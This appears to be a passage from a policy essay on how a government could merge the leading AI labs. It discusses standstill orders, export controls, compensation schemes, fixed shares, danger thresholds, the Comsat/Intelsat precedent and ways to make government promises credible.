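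Britain took powers of this kind while its nationalization bill was still before Parliament. The *Industry Act 1975* let ministers stop people living abroad from taking control of manufacturing companies. But the shipbuilders already knew the government planned to nationalize them, so the British case can't show how well controls work when they are imposed before an announcement.

The main objection to this sequence is that the first step could reveal the rest and start the flight it was meant to prevent. How much it reveals depends on how likely a government with no merger plan would be to take the same step. Suppose the labs think there is a 10 percent chance of a secret merger plan, and that a government with such a plan would certainly restrict exports first. If a government without one had a 30 percent chance of restricting exports, the labs should raise their estimate of a secret plan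 to 27 percent when the restrictions arrive. If that chance were 80 percent, they should raise their estimate only to 12 percent.

Export controls adopted years ahead, for every lab and for publicly stated security reasons, would therefore reveal much less about a planned merger than a sudden order would. A sudden order, if necessary, would have to reach all the labs at the same time and take effect immediately, as the order to Anthropic did in June 2026. The labs might then suspect a merger, but they could no longer lawfully send their weights abroad.

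Inspection would take longer and be harder to explain away, and a lab that suspected a merger could use those months to race. Announcing a baseline date at the outset would discourage racing but reveal the plan. The government could instead wait until talks began to announce the date, and choose one before the first export controls. Britain similarly announced its valuation period a year after that period had ended. A lab that expected such an early date would gain little by racing in the meantime, but one that expected a more recent date would still hurry.

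| | Racing | Leaving | Releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline date | Cuts the reward to the fraction *w*, if labs trust the date | Doesn't prevent it, and may make it cheaper | Doesn't prevent it, and may make it cheaper |
| Standstill order | Blocks it only if the order covers training runs | Blocks transfers but not resignations | Forbids it but cannot undo it |
| Exit controls first | Leaves time to race before the merger | Closes the legal route before talks begin | Outlaws it before talks begin, if the controls cover weights |

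These measures don't stop a lab from fighting the plan politically, and announcing the plan openly gives the lab more time to do so. Britain's first bill listed 43 companies for nationalization. After two years of argument in Parliament, the final act listed 31, largely because the government had agreed to leave out companies that only repaired ships.

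## Terms that give labs a reason to cooperate

A standstill order can forbid a lab from sending its model weights abroad, but it cannot make researchers work hard for a new owner or stop founders from fighting the merger in Congress. A government that wants their cooperation has to offer terms they prefer to the alternatives. No government has made a frontier lab such an offer, so the only guides are reasoning, a few published designs and the history of satellite communications.

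### Two tests

A workable scheme must make joining worth more to each lab than its best alternative, which might be leaving, fighting the plan or staying independent for as long as possible. It must also ensure that no lab ends up better off for having raced or hidden assets before the merger.

A government can make cooperation a lab's best option by improving its offer or by making the alternatives worse. Paulson used the second method when he warned the nine banks in 2008. Threats cost less than compensation, but a lab that expects one has a reason to move or hide assets first.

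A lab's best alternative to merging also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose four labs are worth $100 billion each, and a merger that ends duplicated work would be worth $440 billion, or $110 billion for each lab. But if three merge and slow down, the fourth could take their customers and be worth, say, $150 billion on its own. Each lab would prefer the others to merge without it, so a voluntary merger could fail even though all four would gain from it. The government could pay the last lab extra to join, but that would give every lab a reason to wait. It could instead make staying out less attractive.

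The early-gain test is hard to pass if inspectors are unlikely to find hidden assets. Suppose a lab can keep an asset worth $5 billion out of the merger without reducing its compensation, and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding the asset and taking it. The lab can expect to gain from hiding it unless the penalty is more than $20 billion. If the chance is four in five, a penalty of more than $1.25 billion is enough to remove that gain.

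### Paying close to the market price

Full compensation removes the owners' financial reason to flee, as the formula for a threatened firm showed, but it is expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that buying the leading AI companies at market rates would cost trillions of dollars. At the valuations given earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $3.4 trillion.

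The market price may also reflect hype about AI, in which case the public would pay the owners for profits that never arrive. A promise to buy at the current price makes this worse, because investors can bid the shares up knowing that the government will bear any later fall. Using the price on a past baseline date prevents that, although an unlucky choice of date could fix the price at the top of a boom.

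The government could share this risk with the owners by paying them partly in cash and partly in a claim on the merged company's profits. Suppose the market values a lab at $100 billion. The owners receive $50 billion in cash and a claim that will be worth another $50 billion if that valuation is correct. If the lab turns out to be worth only $40 billion, the claim pays $20 billion and the owners get $70 billion. The public then overpays by $30 billion, compared with $60 billion if it had paid the full price in cash.

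Paying lab owners with a claim on the merged company's profits works better if the merger is meant to make money than if it is meant to slow AI down. If the company held back its best models for safety reasons, its profits would be low even if the market had valued the labs correctly. Owners who expected this would ask for more of the payment in cash.

### Fixed shares in the merged company

If each lab's owners receive a fixed share of the merged company, they all do well or badly together. This removes the gap between winning and losing that drove spending in the earlier contest, provided that the shares are fixed as of a baseline date.

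The strongest lab is more likely to join a merger if shares are proportional to each lab's value than if they are equal. Suppose a lab worth $200 billion merges with three labs worth $50 billion each. Its owners would keep $200 billion with proportional shares, but with equal shares they would hold a quarter of a $350 billion company, or $87.5 billion, and would have a strong reason to resist.

Fixed shares weaken the reason to race but create a reason to hide assets. If a lab with a quarter of the merged company hands over a secret training method worth $4 billion, its owners gain only $1 billion. The founders might gain more by keeping the method secret and using it in a new company later. Fixed shares also only partly deter a lab from publishing its weights. If the release costs the merged company $20 billion, the lab's quarter share loses only $5 billion. To make the lab bear the full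 loss, the terms would have to charge it for the other $15 billion.

Investors can partly arrange fixed shares for themselves. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that an investor who fears one company will win everything can buy shares in all the likely winners. But founders and employees usually hold most of their wealth in one lab, and they decide how fast the lab works.

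### Jobs and influence

A promise of continued employment may not be enough to keep researchers. Belfield writes that protecting a project from foreign spies could require staff to work in small, windowless rooms without their phones, answer investigators' questions about their finances and private lives, and get permission to attend conferences abroad. Some government facilities employ only citizens. He expects rules this strict to hurt recruitment and retention and to slow research. A guaranteed job would be of little use to foreign researchers who could not get security clearance, so the terms would have to offer them a route to clearance or work that did not require it.

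Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes hiring one or more companies to do the research, which would let many researchers keep their current employer. If only one company got the contract, though, the labs would compete for it much as they would to lead a merged entity.

Leaders are harder to satisfy, because only one of the four chief executives can run the merged company. The government could give each of them a veto over a short list of decisions, such as releasing a model that failed a safety test. A founder who mainly fears a reckless successor might value that veto more than the top job. But the list would have to leave out emergency measures, because if any of the four could block a shutdown, the merged company might be more dangerous than four separate labs.

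### A published danger threshold

A government could promise to leave the labs independent until one of their models reached a published danger threshold, such as the ability to do most AI research without human help. While models remained well below that threshold, labs could invest without guessing each year whether a takeover was coming.

Labs' behavior near the threshold would depend on the merger's other terms. A lab that expected to lose money or control in the merger would have a reason to stop just short of the threshold, which a government worried about safety might welcome. It would also have a reason to make its model look weaker than it was. A trailing lab that expected a generous share might instead rush to cross the threshold, triggering the merger for everyone. The threshold therefore works best if the merger would make each lab only slightly better off.

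The choice of test matters too. Belfield says regulators often use the computing used in a training run as a proxy for danger, because they may learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for any run above 10^27 arithmetic operations, a limit that officials could change as algorithms improved. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. A committee can consider what the model actually does, but labs could lobby it, and a computing limit is easier to check in advance.

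*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists a milder agreement, in which labs promise to pause development if a model breaches a safety threshold. A lab would give up much less by pausing than by merging, so it would have less reason to conceal a breach.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Labs may agree more easily while each still has a reasonable chance of losing. In the earlier contest, four equal labs each spent $18.75 billion. If the winner ends up with $120 billion and each loser with $20 billion, each lab can expect an average of $26.25 billion after paying for the race. If all four agree beforehand to share the results equally and not race, each gets $45 billion. Once the race is over, the winner would have to give up $75 billion to honor the same deal, so the agreement is of little use if labs can leave it freely.

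Overconfidence could keep the labs from signing. A lab that thought the same spending gave it an even chance of winning would expect $51.25 billion from the race and turn down the $45 billion, and all four could make this mistake at once.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit their output or divide a market may be breaking it. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage labs from cooperating on safety. He proposes new legislation or official guidance to clarify what cooperation is legal. A pact to pool profits would need much firmer legal protection than joint safety tests, so the government would probably have to authorize it before the labs signed.

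OpenAI once made a one-sided promise of this kind. Its 2018 charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated April 26, does not repeat the promise. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company seems to have stopped emphasizing the promise without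 formally withdrawing it.

The promise fails the participation test in any case, because OpenAI's owners would receive nothing for helping a rival. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has owned only about a quarter of the company since a restructuring in October 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Most of the shares therefore belong to other owners, who would probably lose money if OpenAI stopped competing. The company would also decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help.

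OpenAI's leaders now favor an arrangement that would bind their competitors too. In June 2026 Altman and his research chief, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

### Comsat and Intelsat

Congress faced a similar choice about communications satellites in 1962. The telephone company AT&T had just launched its own satellite, Telstar, and looked able to dominate the new industry. Congress set up Comsat, a private company with a federal mandate, rather than leave the industry to AT&T or create a state agency. Communications carriers could buy up to half of the shares, and the public bought the rest. The president appointed three of the 15 directors, and the shareholders elected the others. AT&T gave up the chance to lead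 the industry alone but became Comsat's largest shareholder.

In 1964 Comsat and other countries' representatives formed Intelsat, which built a global satellite network. Comsat started with 61 percent of the investment and managed the system. According to Bostrom, members' votes depended on how much they invested and how much they used the network, with extra rules to protect smaller members. The other countries gained power over time, and under the permanent agreements of 1973 no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the governing board.

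Intelsat's temporary terms probably made joining easier, because countries that disliked American dominance could expect to renegotiate. But the satellite industry had barely begun, so AT&T had much less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Intelsat also tolerated rivals, including Intersputnik, built by the Soviet Union and its allies, and national or regional systems launched by several countries. A rival satellite network takes customers from Intelsat, but one outside lab with a dangerous model could defeat the purpose of an AI merger.

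Forethought's draft treaty adapts Intelsat to AGI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founding countries 15 percent between them. All countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and major decisions, such as which lab should do the research, would need a two-thirds majority. Companies could own shares but not vote. Nonvoting shares might satisfy investors, but they give lab founders who care about control little reason to join.

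Members would also agree to prevent unapproved frontier training outside the project, so a lab could not wait for the others to join and then compete with them. Forethought calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

### An allied project that absorbs the companies late

One of the open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is how a US national project could bring in other AI projects. Barnett and Scher consider such a project unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt. Belfield's design, published as a preprint in July 2025, offers one answer to their question.

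Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading technology companies. It would start with a pilot that trained one frontier model, then decide every year or two whether to buy the next generation of chips. If all went well, it would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but Belfield would not ban companies from training frontier models themselves. Companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models or develop products from the partnership's models.

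Companies would have reason to join this arrangement because members could profit from frontier AI, while those outside would gradually lose the means to compete. Belfield thinks letting companies profit is the most likely way to win their active help. Starting with a pilot also lets companies see how the government treats its partners before they commit much.

The slow start makes the early-gain test harder to pass. A lab that expects the partnership to get all the best chips in a few years has a reason to buy as many as it can now and use them before the terms change. Belfield says partners could always withdraw, but once the partnership controlled the chip supply, a company that left would have nowhere to buy more chips, so the labs would face the obsolescing bargain.

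Private investment has also weakened one of Belfield's arguments. In 2024 he expected computing clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies, which would make sharing the cost attractive. Since then, Anthropic alone has taken on commitments of that size and raised a record sum when it went public. Labs that can raise this much money have less need for a partner, unless investors become less willing to fund them.

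### Leaving the companies in private hands

Bostrom would avoid nationalization. In his model, one or more private companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The government promises not to seize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. Because the owners keep their property, they have much less reason to flee.

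Bostrom also argues that wide ownership is fairer than nationalization, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. The comparison is rough, and he acknowledges that people in poor countries would still have very little influence. They might own no shares under either arrangement.

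The model rules out seizure but allows a merger. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should develop AGI. If a single developer seemed safer, the government could license only one company, or waive antitrust law and let it buy its rivals. Rivals that lost the right to operate would have to accept whatever price they could get, so each lab would compete hard for the license. Giving every lab's owners fixed shares in the licensed company would reduce that competition.

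### Whether a government can keep its word

All these terms depend on promises, and a government that can take over a lab may also be able to break them. The labs' position is weakest just after the merger, when they have handed over their assets but have not yet received the promised payments, vetoes and jobs. The researchers' threat to resign would also lose force as AI took over more of their work.

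A statute is the simplest way to make a promise, but a later Congress can repeal it. A contract offers more protection. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and regulators then seized some of the acquiring institutions. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. The ruling came seven years after the rules changed, which is a long time for a lab to wait, and damages would not restore a veto that founders had lost.

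The terms must also name someone independent to enforce them. In 2012, the regulator running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac agreed to give the Treasury nearly all of the companies' profits. The government was on both sides of the deal, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' main claim against the deal. The labs' former owners would need their own trustee with the right to sue.

Both sides would need less trust if the government put money in escrow, where an independent trustee holds it until they have done what they agreed. Suppose the government offers a lab's owners $100 billion, but they think there is only a 60 percent chance it will pay. The offer is worth $60 billion to them, so they refuse if their best alternative is worth $80 billion. If the government puts half the money in escrow first, the offer is worth $80 billion, matching the alternative. The trustee could release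 the money in stages as inspectors accounted for the lab's weights and code, which would also discourage the lab from hiding them. But putting half the value of Anthropic and OpenAI in escrow would take about $1.7 trillion, and a founder's influence over research can't be put in escrow.

Treaties could protect promises about control, because a government that broke them would also be in dispute with its allies. Ordinary investment treaties protect foreign investors, not a country's own companies, so they would do little for the labs themselves. Bostrom suggests new agreements to protect international investment in the labs, backed by assets abroad. If the United States broke an agreement, other countries could seize the data centers on their territory. He also describes a technical version, in which American data centers keep running only while enough foreign governments send them a coded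 signal.

A government planning a merger would find it hard to accept these safeguards. Bostrom wants labs to keep some data centers and perhaps model weights abroad so that their own government cannot seize everything, but exit controls and standstill orders exist to stop labs from moving such assets out of the country. Forethought proposes similar shutdown switches but doubts that the United States would agree to them. As an alternative, it suggests that each founding country own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Money in escrow offers less protection, but it does not require sending weights abroad.

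The table assumes that the labs believe the government's promises. If they do not, each term has less effect.

| Term | Racing | Leaving | Releasing weights | Resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation near market value | May encourage it if recent progress raises the price | Weakens it strongly for owners | Weakens it if the payment falls after a release | Weakens it among investors, less among founders |
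| Fixed proportional shares | Weaken it strongly | Weaken it if the shares are worth more than the way out | Weaken it slightly, unless the lab bears the whole loss | Weaken it, especially at trailing labs |
| Roles for staff and leaders | Weaken it if the roles do not depend on rank | Weaken it among researchers and founders | Weaken it among founders who fear losing influence | Weaken it among leaders |
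| Published danger threshold | Slows labs that would lose from a merger, hurries those that would gain | Postpones it | Postpones it | Weakens it while the threshold is far off |
| Agreement before a leader emerges | Weakens it if no lab can withdraw | Weakens it if the agreement covers assets abroad | Weakens it if the agreement forbids release | Weakens it, because the labs have already consented |
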